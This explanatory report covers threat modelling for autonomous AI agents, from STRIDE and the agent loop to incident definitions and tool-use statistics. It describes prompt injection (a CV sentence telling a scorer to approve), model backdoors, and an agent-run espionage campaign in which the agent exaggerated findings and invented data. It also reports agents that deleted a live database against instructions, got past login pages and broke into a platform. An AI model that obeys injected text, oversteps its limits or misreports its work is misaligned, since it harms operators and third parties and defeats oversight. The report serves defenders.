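# Threat modelling for autonomous AI agents: what they can observe, what they can cause and how long they can persist

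## What is a threat model, and what changes when software can act on its own?

Threat modelling means working out how a system could cause or suffer harm, ideally before anyone relies on it. The resulting threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, who or what threatens it, how harm could occur, and what the people responsible will do about it. It can be a diagram with notes, a few pages of text or a list of tasks for engineers. Microsoft began recommending a common method to its product teams in 1999, and the practice has since become a normal part of designing secure software.

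AI agents are a recent addition to the systems that need a threat model. An agent uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) to pursue a goal. It chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human direction. For example, an agent can file an expense claim rather than just explain the company's travel policy, as a chatbot would. Three kinds of defender have reason to model what an agent might do: the operator who runs it, the developer who built its language model, and third parties who may be affected by its actions.

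### The vocabulary

*Glossary of terminology* (Kohnfelder, Heymann and Miller, 2022) defines assets as the data worth protecting and the systems that manage those data. In a company's system for repaying travel expenses, the assets are employees' bank details, the record of approved claims and the software that sends payments. A threat is a potential harm to an asset. An adversary is a person who plans or carries out that harm, such as a thief outside the company or an employee with a valid login who claims for taxi rides that never happened.

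Kohnfelder and colleagues describe the attack surface as the adversary's point of entry. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a wider definition, which covers every point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. For the expense system, that includes the connection to the bank as well as the login page and the form for uploading receipts. The wider definition suits agents better, because an agent's outgoing actions matter as much as the text that reaches it.

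A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that should be trusted to different degrees. A photo of a receipt crosses one when it moves from an employee's phone to the company's server, and that crossing is a natural place for a check. Blast radius is the most damage that could result if a given agent misbehaved or a given account or credential were misused. A login that can approve everyone's claims has a much larger blast radius than one that can only submit claims for one employee.

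### Four questions

Much current threat modelling follows a framework of four questions. Adam Shostack (2024) explains them word by word in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. He worked out the phrasing between 2006 and 2014 and advises against changing it.

To answer "What are we working on?", a team needs a shared picture of the system, often a diagram of how data flow through it. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team can still easily change its current work, whereas reopening finished parts is slow and expensive. The "we" matters because every threat model takes somebody's perspective. An agent's operator and its developer, for example, will draw different pictures of it. Shostack thinks the work goes better when the team states its perspective openly.

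The question "What can go wrong?" is worded plainly so that an executive or a new engineer can answer it without first learning what specialists mean by "threat".

A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by mitigating a risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it. The company in the example might require a second approval for large claims (mitigation), stop collecting passport scans that nobody uses (elimination), accept the occasional padded taxi fare (acceptance) and insure itself against fraud (transfer). Shostack regards a recorded decision *not* to act, with the reason, as a useful result.

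The question "Did we do a good job?" is about whether the exercise was both effective and efficient. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles that Shostack helped to write, uses "good enough" instead of "good". Shostack accepts that this wording helps beginners but thinks it distracts from the long run, when a team can check whether serious flaws are becoming rarer.

### STRIDE and other aids

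Teams that want a more structured way to identify what can go wrong often use STRIDE, a checklist whose name is an acronym for six kinds of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) presented it to their colleagues at Microsoft in *The threats to our products*. Under Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, engineers check each element of the data-flow diagram, and its interactions, for each kind of threat. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* links the categories to the security properties that guard against them.

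| Category | Property at stake | Example in the expense system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A thief files a claim under an employee's login |
| Tampering | Integrity | An employee raises the amount on a claim after approval |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A manager approves a false claim, then denies it, and no log settles the matter |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | One employee can open a page of everybody's bank details |
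| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of junk requests keeps the system offline on payday |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary employee gains the power to approve claims |

Attack trees add a way to compare routes to a single goal by cost or difficulty. Schneier (1999) introduced them in *Attack Trees* with the example of a safe. MITRE ATT&CK adds a shared catalogue of how real adversaries have behaved, as Nickels and Pennington (2019) describe in *Turning Intelligence into Action with MITRE ATT&CK*.

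All of these aids predate language-model agents. The security non-profit OWASP argues in *Agentic AI* (2025) that methods such as STRIDE grew out of traditional software flaws and need extending or mapping to AI. MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, of attacks on AI systems. STRIDE's six categories still fit the harms an agent can do, since an agent can leak a file or overload a server like any other program. The difficulty comes earlier, when analysts must describe what the system will do and on whose behalf. Knowing how an agent works helps with that description.

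### The parts of an agent

The model supplies the reasoning, but it only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that runs the agent's loop, passes information to the model and carries out its tool calls. Usage varies. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses "harness" for the instructions and guardrails a model works under, while Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) extends the word to the loop and the tools. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for much the same thing.

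A tool is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model, for example to search the web or submit a payment form. Memory holds what the agent retains, either for one session or, in a separate store, across many. Other systems accept credentials, such as passwords and access keys, as proof of identity or of a right to act. The harness and its tools run on one or more hosts, which are physical or virtual computers.

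Agents can start work without a person typing a request. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and agencies from Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, describes how designers set triggers, which are conditions that cause an agent to act. Some systems can also create sub-agents for parts of a task, according to the paper. An operator who answers the question "What are we working on?" by naming a model has therefore left out most of the system.

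### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail how these parts work together in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own machine. The same sequence fits an expense agent whose user asks it to submit the receipts from a business trip.

1. The harness assembles a prompt, the text on which the model will work. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the environment and the user's request.
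2. The model reads the prompt and generates a response, which is either a message for the user or a request to call a tool. In this case it asks to open the photograph of the hotel bill.
3. The harness carries out the call.
4. The harness adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can now take the contents of the bill into account.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user and requests no further tools. Bolin counts everything from the user's input to that message as one turn, which may contain hundreds of tool calls. In Anthropic's version of this example, the expense system flags the hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap amount, so it requests permission to look up the company's policy and then revises its plan.

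The most useful detail for a defender is in step 3, where the model requests an action but conventional code performs it. That code can refuse the request, record it or hold it for a person's approval. Step 4 also affects record-keeping. A model can handle only so much text at once, so when a Codex conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a condensed version. The prompt is then no longer a full record of what the agent read and did, and an operator who wants one has to keep a separate log.

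### Instructions and data arrive together

Conventional software can keep commands separate from the data they work on, as databases do with parameterised queries. Attackers used to type fragments of SQL, the database's command language, into web forms, and badly written sites would run them. A parameterised query prevents this by marking the visitor's input as data, so that the database can never execute it.

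Language models have no equivalent. The hotel bill in step 4 is added to the same sequence of text as the operator's instructions, and the model predicts what should follow from all of it. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes an example involving a recruitment system. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve the application, and the model, whose task was only to score the CV, may comply.

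Developers do label the parts of a prompt. In Codex, for example, each item in the initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, and models can be trained to respect such labels. David C accepts that such measures make injection harder, but he argues that they impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and that injection may never be completely fixed. His argument is based on how the models work and does not prove that a complete fix is impossible. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in a more optimistic conclusion, also concedes that its layered defences are no guarantee. A defender should therefore assume that some injected text will succeed, and plan for what the agent could do next.

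### Behaviour is not fixed in advance

An ordinary expense program follows steps that a programmer wrote, and a reviewer can trace them. An agent works out its own steps for each task. In *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent can learn to use an unfamiliar tool by reading documentation while it runs. A reviewer cannot list everything such a system will do, but listing what it *could* do is more tractable. These possible actions make up the agent's action space, which is determined by its tools, credentials and network access.

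Even a careful threat model can go out of date without any change to the harness, the code around the AI model. Anthropic observes that a harness contains assumptions about what a model cannot do unaided, and that these become outdated as models improve. A safeguard that depends on the agent being unable to work something out therefore needs review with every new model.

Software whose behaviour is not fixed in advance also fits poorly into the older vocabulary of threat modelling, in which an adversary is a person. NIST lists, along with attacks on models and planted backdoors, the risk that a model nobody has tampered with may threaten a system's security, for instance by meeting its goal literally in a way its designers did not intend.

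Su and colleagues want future agents to anticipate failures and regulate their own behaviour, and they warn against relying only on fixed access controls. David C instead emphasises safeguards outside the model that behave the same way every time. The two approaches can be combined, but external limits are the sounder basis for an operator's threat model, because most operators cannot retrain a model and a safeguard that depends on the model's judgement can fail when an injected instruction misleads it.

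### Authority on loan

An agent usually acts with someone else's authority. It might file claims with an employee's login or query a database through a company account. Security engineers have long called the weakness this creates the confused deputy problem.

An office assistant has a key to the personnel files. A stranger leaves a note in the in-tray asking for the Jones file to be copied and posted to an address. The assistant handles such notes every day and does what this one asks. The stranger gets the file without a key or a break-in, because the assistant, who was allowed to open the files, used the company's authority for the stranger's purpose.

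The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, in which the deputy is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler could write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for some optional output, the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy wrote that the program "serves two masters" and could not indicate whose authority it was using for which file. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file and did not have one.

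OWASP applies the idea to an agent with wider database access than the person instructing it, who can then use the agent to obtain records they couldn't otherwise reach. This is harder to fix than Hardy's case. His compiler could use the right token for each file because its code kept the two jobs separate, but a model that draws on one mixed stream of text may not reliably track whose request it is serving. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He recommends taking the decision away from the model by reducing an agent's privileges, while it processes text from some party, to those that party would have. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no access to sensitive tools. This makes the agent less convenient, since people often want one so that it will read their email and deal with it.

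### Least privilege and sandboxes

Two older principles limit the damage when an agent goes wrong. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, and NIST's *least privilege* entry already covers "processes acting on behalf of users". The expense agent should be able to read one folder of receipts and submit claims for one employee, but not approve them.

This reduces the possible damage but cannot eliminate it, because an injected instruction can still misuse whatever access the task requires. Permissions that look harmless individually can also cause harm in combination, so an operator has to assess them as a set. OWASP describes an agent that fetches sensitive data with one tool and reveals it in a response that a user can see, without breaking any single restriction.

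A sandbox is a restricted environment that keeps a program away from most of the host's resources. According to NIST's *Sandbox* entry, a program inside one usually cannot reach the file system or the network. An agent's sandbox may not cover all of its tools. The Codex sandbox Bolin describes applies to the command-line tool that comes with the product, while tools that users connect from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. An operator who hears that an agent is "sandboxed" should ask which tools the sandbox covers.

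## Who or what is the threat: an attacker, a user or the agent itself?

Tight permissions and a good sandbox limit the damage an agent can do, whatever the cause. To choose between other safeguards, a defender has to know where the harm comes from. Suppose that a company's expense agent is looking for a missing hotel bill and downloads the bills of forty other guests from the hotel's booking system. There are four possible explanations:

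- An outsider steered the agent, by hiding an instruction in a booking confirmation.
- A person used the agent against others. An employee wanted to know who else had stayed at the hotel and told the agent to find out.
- The agent made a mistake. The hotel's website returned every bill for that date and the agent saved them all.
- The agent broke its limits to reach its goal. Its instructions confined it to the company's own systems, but the claim needed a bill, so it found a way past the hotel's login page.

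*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) separates flaws within the agent from attacks by outsiders and from failures that arise as agents interact with their surroundings. The survey discusses the use of agents as weapons separately. Its category of internal flaws includes both mistakes and misaligned values. A defender has reason to distinguish the two, because a barrier that stops an agent from making a mistake may only delay a misaligned agent that tries to get around it.

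### An outsider who steers someone else's agent

The defender should assume that an attacker who uses prompt injection has hostile intent but may have little skill, because the attacker only needs to write some text and put it where the agent will read it. The agent supplies the access and technical ability. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning dated 5 December, lists emails, vendor invoices and customer tickets among the places where adversaries can hide such text. The FBI advises designing any internal system that reads outside material so that it cannot make payments, modify records or change settings without human approval.

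Persistence, meaning that an agent's influence continues after its session ends, depends here on the planted text. An instruction hidden in a shared document can affect every agent that opens the document, even if the attacker is no longer active. Some attackers instead plant a backdoor in the model, a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal triggers. This takes more skill, but the backdoor can last as long as the model is in use.

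### A person who uses an agent against others

The intent here is the person's own. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Defenders should therefore expect familiar motives, such as theft and espionage, but should no longer infer an attacker's skill from the quality or volume of the work. The safest assumption is also that a determined attacker will return after losing an account.

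The most detailed public case is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it describes as Chinese and state-sponsored, using its coding agent against roughly 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main escalations. In one sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage.

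The agent also exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented data, so the attackers had to check what it told them. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but that judgement is a year old and a defender shouldn't rely on it. Anthropic expects less experienced groups to become capable of similar campaigns, but this case cannot confirm that because the attackers were well resourced. Anthropic also could not see what they did with other companies' models.

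The NCSC, which published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November, had seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software originally built for authorised security testing. It worked faster and more exhaustively than people and cost little to run, but it exploited no new kinds of weakness and was easy to detect. The NCSC thought that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. In early November, officials had said that software flaws were being found at a growing rate without a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

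The FBI's warning describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October 2026 against organisations worldwide in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. It names no victims and gives no total. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI announced no arrests and that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure organisations.

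These reports show that deliberate misuse is happening in several countries and sectors, but not how common it is. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, tags Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse with 37 codes of the kind Anthropic assigns to threat actors, which hints at the scale of misuse.

### An agent that makes a mistake

Even a capable agent can cause harm by mistake, without hostile intent. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live production database during a freeze on changes, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss to a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site.

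They tested this explanation, and those in many other incident reports, by rebuilding each event offline in two versions that differed only in whether they contained the hazard the report blamed. In the Replit replication, current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs without it. Across all the replications, agents based on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with the hazard and at most 1 per cent without it.

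When Wang and colleagues added a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, the rate of harm fell for all five models, and to 2 per cent for one of them. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the rate stayed at 83 to 98 per cent. An agent that stops when it learns of the danger was probably not trying to cause harm, so a defender should assume that the agent is competent but doesn't know what is dangerous in its surroundings. An agent that causes harm by mistake has no plan to continue, but the data it deleted stay deleted, and the next agent will face the same hazard.

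### An agent that breaks its limits to reach its goal

When the agent itself is the threat, its intent comes from the task. It may bypass a control without wishing anyone harm, simply because that is the quickest way to finish what the operator asked for. A defender should assume that the agent is as good at getting around safeguards as it is at the work itself, and that it may keep trying until the session ends. Any changes it makes can outlast the session. In 2026, for example, agents behaved in unsanctioned ways during cyber testing at the UK AI Security Institute, and OpenAI's agents, also under test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

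It can be hard to tell a broken limit from a mistake. Wang and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent's entry into Australian government health portals, which the government began investigating in September 2026. When the researchers rebuilt the reported event, the five models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 runs. This could be called a mistake, because a working login was available, or a broken limit, because the area was restricted. An investigator deciding between the two would need to know what the agent had been told and what it had read about the restriction.

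### What counts as a control incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), is voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Like the FBI's warning, it uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI, a usage that Skinner attributes to a Trump administration executive order. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used to test AI models.

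The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the task or ensure human oversight. A control incident can occur during development, testing or ordinary use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

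Under the US legal definition that the agencies cite, a cybersecurity incident endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or violates or threatens to violate security rules. The agencies explain that a control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which may be any system or the information in it. An agent that gets past the hotel's login page against its instructions causes both kinds of incident. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission may cause only a control incident. The espionage campaign was a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the agent did what people directed it to do.

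The definition does not depend on motive, so the Replit deletion appears to qualify. The agent broke an explicit instruction, even if it was not trying to evade the freeze. An expense agent that enters the wrong amount on a claim would not qualify, because it has made a mistake within its limits.

### Why prompt injection counts as "instructed"

The agencies call an action uninstructed only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. In a footnote, they therefore treat actions resulting from prompt injection or deliberately backdoored models as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. This makes more sense from the model's side than from the operator's, because an agent that obeys a planted sentence is still following an instruction, even though the operator never gave it.

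The right response depends on who, if anyone, directed the agent's action. If an outsider did, investigators need to find the planted text, remove it and look for whoever wrote it. The operator should also cut the agent's access while it reads material that could contain such text. If nobody directed the action, the same model may behave the same way for other customers, so the developer has to examine the model and everyone who runs it has reason to check their controls.

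Excluding prompt injection also affects the statistics. A count of control incidents that included it would rise whenever attackers became more active, even if agents left to themselves were behaving better. The drawback of excluding it is that two events with identical damage can end up in different records, and an operator without a full log of what the agent read may be unable to tell which record an event belongs in. The definition's phrase "primary cause" also leaves mixed cases to judgement. For example, an attacker might plant a request only for a file, and the agent might then disable a safeguard that the request never mentioned.

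### One event, three defenders

In the hotel example, the operator is the company, the developer is the firm that supplies its model, and the third party is the hotel. Each sees a different part of the event.

| | Operator (the company) | Developer (the model's supplier) | Third party (the hotel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | The agent's instructions, permissions and, if it kept them, logs | Requests to its model, including similar ones from other customers | Unusual traffic and the list of bills downloaded |
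| What it may not know | Whether the model does this elsewhere | What the agent changed inside the company or the hotel | Whether a person or an agent was responsible, and why |
| What it can do | Stop the agent and revoke its credentials | Suspend an account, retrain the model, warn other customers | Block the traffic, preserve evidence, tell its guests |

A developer that tests its own agent is also the operator, so it has both sets of records. In the espionage case, Anthropic was only the developer, but it could see activity directed at many organisations at once. It banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

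Third parties usually have the least information and no say in how the agent is set up. In a readiness checklist, the security training organisation SANS asks companies whether their response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they would owe their customers. Parnes (2026) argues in the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and accept reports from them, but it is voluntary, so a hotel cannot rely on either. The hotel's threat model should therefore work without knowing the intruder's motive. The FBI's advice to automate the first steps of containment, such as revoking compromised credentials and isolating affected systems, is suitable because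 those steps do not require identifying who or what is behind the activity.

### How far is an agent like a malicious insider?

Security teams already plan for the malicious insider, an employee or contractor who abuses legitimate access. An agent also starts inside the defences, with a valid login and a reason to open files, and its activity can look like ordinary work. An operator can therefore reuse the controls it applies to trusted staff, such as least privilege, a second approval for large payments and logs that the person being monitored cannot edit.

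The comparison with an employee fails because an agent can act much faster. At its peak, the espionage campaign involved thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. A weekly log check might catch an employee who copies a few files each evening, but an agent could finish before anyone has read the first alert. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports a related warning from the NCSC and its partners abroad that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review.

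Agents also differ from employees in that a company can run many copies of one model, which will tend to share its weaknesses. If a hundred employees read the same misleading file, some will probably be suspicious, but a hundred copies of one agent may all react similarly. The copies can also work in parallel, as groups of instances did in the espionage campaign. An operator should therefore estimate the combined blast radius of all the copies that share a weakness, not just that of a single copy.

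An insider also usually has a lasting motive, such as money or a grievance. Employers can look for signs of it or deter the insider with the threat of prosecution. An agent has no settled motive to screen for in the same way, and its behaviour can change with the task, the text it has just read or a new version of the model. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, adding one warning prevented much of the harm, whereas a warning would probably not stop a vengeful employee. An agent's past good conduct is also weaker evidence than a person's, because its next task may contain a hazard it has never met. The insider model is therefore a sound guide to how much access an agent should have, but it is poor at predicting when the agent will misuse that access.

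### Can the four sources be ranked?

No current data support ranking these threats by frequency. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. They classed 110 as attacks or attempted attacks in the wild and 92 as failures with no adversary. Real harm occurred in 92 records in the first group and 87 in the second. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found no attacker in 62 of their 72 incidents with real-world harm.

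Different counting rules explain at least part of the gap. Wang and colleagues counted only events in which an agent based on a language model acted through a tool. Kumar and colleagues also included attacks on AI systems, cases in which a person acted on a system's output, and autonomous physical machines. Their registry counts a whole attack campaign as one record, the same as a single deleted database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) keeps 695 of the 3,754 records in two public collections. It excludes research findings with no deployed system and harms that did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. Each rule suits its study's purpose but changes which source looks most common.

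Publicity distorts the counts too. A deleted database is hard to miss, but data theft through an injected instruction may never be discovered. News reports can blame the wrong cause. Wang and colleagues cite a headline about an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the deletion to human error. In the registry, 285 records are researchers' demonstrations or disclosures of weaknesses, and only five of these involved real harm. A defender who counted them as incidents would greatly overestimate how often such attacks succeed in practice.

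Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry for that purpose. Their "no adversary" category also combines mistakes with broken limits, and evidence specifically about agents escaping control is thin. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) draws on a dataset of 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations. Still, a threat model that considered only attackers would have missed nearly half of the registry's real-harm records and most of those that Wang and colleagues studied.

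## How can an agent's capabilities be sorted and measured?

A defender can work out what an agent would be able to do without knowing which source of harm is most likely. Whatever the cause, the harm has to come through the agent's action space. Researchers have tried to describe that space by scoring how much an agent can change and in what environment, and by counting the tools that developers publish and download.

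### Efficacy: how much an agent can change, and where

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment. It depends on how much control the agent has over outcomes and how much those outcomes matter to people.

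They distinguish four levels of causal impact. At the observation-only level, an agent cannot modify anything. At the constrained level, it has few actions, or weak ones, and its effects are usually local and temporary. At the intermediate level, it can make substantial, lasting changes, often across several systems. At the comprehensive level, it has close to full control.

They also distinguish three kinds of environment. A simulated environment has strict boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the agent affects tangible objects directly, and the results may be irreversible. Combining the two scales gives a score from E.0 to E.5, shown here with three of their examples.

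| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Constrained | E.1 (AlphaGo) | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools) | E.4 (Waymo car) |
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

An agent's efficacy score depends on what it can affect, not on how skilled it is. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person but scores only E.1, because it can affect nothing except the game. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools, scores E.2 because people may act on its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, reaches E.3 when it can control a browser and send commands to other software. Waymo's driverless car scores E.4 because it moves through real traffic and often cannot undo its actions. An operator can raise an agent's score without changing the model, by giving it more tools or putting it in an environment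 where its actions have greater consequences.

Below the top row, each step up in impact or in environment adds one point. The matrix thus treats complete control of a simulation as equivalent to constrained control of a physical machine, which is debatable. The zeros in the top row are also debatable, because reading alone can do harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as rough guides and accept that the weightings may need adjusting. In a footnote, they suggest a more exact measure of control called empowerment, a number between 0 and 1 for how far an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. Constrained agents would score below 0.33 and comprehensive ones 0.67 or above. They do not calculate empowerment for their examples, and it would not measure how much the outcomes matter.

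Software agents do not fit neatly into the three environments. When Replit's agent deleted a live database, no person carried out the deletion for it, so the environment was not mediated, but the agent did not handle a physical object either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have the same difficulty classifying Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they say acts mainly through a mediated environment but can also act more directly. An agent labelled "mediated" may therefore act without anybody checking its work.

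### Counting the tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) measured action spaces by collecting 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as one for reading a calendar and another for adding appointments.

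Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, which produced 73,338 possible servers. After Stein removed duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly defined tools, 19,388 remained. A language model then sorted their tools by direct impact:

- Perception tools let an agent access and read data, for example by searching the web or querying a database.
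- Reasoning tools help it analyse or plan, as a calculator does.
- Action tools change something outside the agent. They include tools for editing files, sending emails and steering drones.

These categories come from NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which reports on a workshop with about 140 experts. Stein also asked whether each server was narrow-purpose or general-purpose. A tool that can only send cryptocurrency through one company's service is narrow-purpose, while one that controls a mouse or a web browser is general-purpose because it works in an environment that nobody has restricted in advance.

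To check the model's sorting, Stein had people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning classify samples without seeing its answers. They agreed with the model about direct impact for 81 per cent of tools, but about generality for only 72 per cent of servers. The figures for perception and action are therefore more reliable than those for narrow and general tools.

Nobody outside the companies concerned can see how often agents call these tools, so Stein used downloads as a stand-in. Monthly download figures were available for 3,854 servers, which together offer 42,498 tools. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. A summary of the same study, the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting figure as 24 per cent, which hardly changes the trend. Among tools from registered companies, the share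 rose more steeply, from 21 to 71 per cent.

Much of the growth came from tools for controlling browsers and whole computers. General-purpose tools rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, and 94 per cent of the general-purpose downloads involved servers that could act as well as read. General-purpose tools make an inventory less informative for threat modelling. An operator who sees "send cryptocurrency" on a list knows what could go wrong, but an agent with "control the browser" could download an invoice, install malware or send cryptocurrency through a website.

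### Software first, with money following

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 per cent of published tools, and servers mainly for such work received 90 per cent of downloads. Business, finance and customer service came next, with 18 per cent of tools but about 5 per cent of server downloads. The number of publicly available servers that could execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency, where a sender has fewer ways to reverse a transfer.

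To estimate the stakes, Stein matched action tools to occupations in a US government database that records how much workers say their decisions affect other people, reputations and money. Most tools supported medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration, but high-stakes financial occupations had more tools than expected from the general pattern. Occupation is a crude proxy for a tool's stakes, because a tool for a high-stakes occupation may do only a minor part of the job. For example, the medical tools Stein found could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

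### What downloads cannot show

Download counts don't measure how often agents call a server's tools. A developer may install a server and try it only once, while a company may install one copy and use it a million times. The counts also leave out cached copies, private mirrors and servers that agents reach remotely. Stein warns that the counts may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out.

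Stein counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so someone who installs a file server only to read documents also adds to the total for its editing tools. The 65 per cent is therefore better evidence of what agents are equipped to do than of what they actually do. The figure is still useful for a threat model because an attacker can misuse a tool that the operator installed but never needed.

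The data cover only public tools. Companies also build private ones, which may include those with the highest stakes. Agents increasingly help to write new tools, and the share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. If agents start making tools as they need them without publishing them, Stein's method will stop working.

Records of actual calls provide a partial check on Stein's figure of 90 per cent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 calls made through its public programming interface. Software engineering was clearly the largest category, but it accounted for only nearly half of the calls. The two figures cover different populations and use different categories, so the gap between them does not measure the error in Stein's. It is consistent, however, with his finding that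 download data over-represent developers.

### Why autonomy is a separate dimension

A defender cannot learn from an inventory of tools or an efficacy score whether anyone approves what the agent does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a choice that developers can make separately from the agent's abilities and tools, and sets out five levels according to the user's role. The same expense agent can be designed to operate at any of these levels.

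| Level | User's role | What the expense agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Reads a receipt when asked, while the employee fills in the claim |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with the employee, who can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and prepares the claims, and asks the employee for missing details or preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Prepares everything, then waits for approval before submitting |
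| 5 | Observer | Submits the claims itself, while the employee monitors and can step in |

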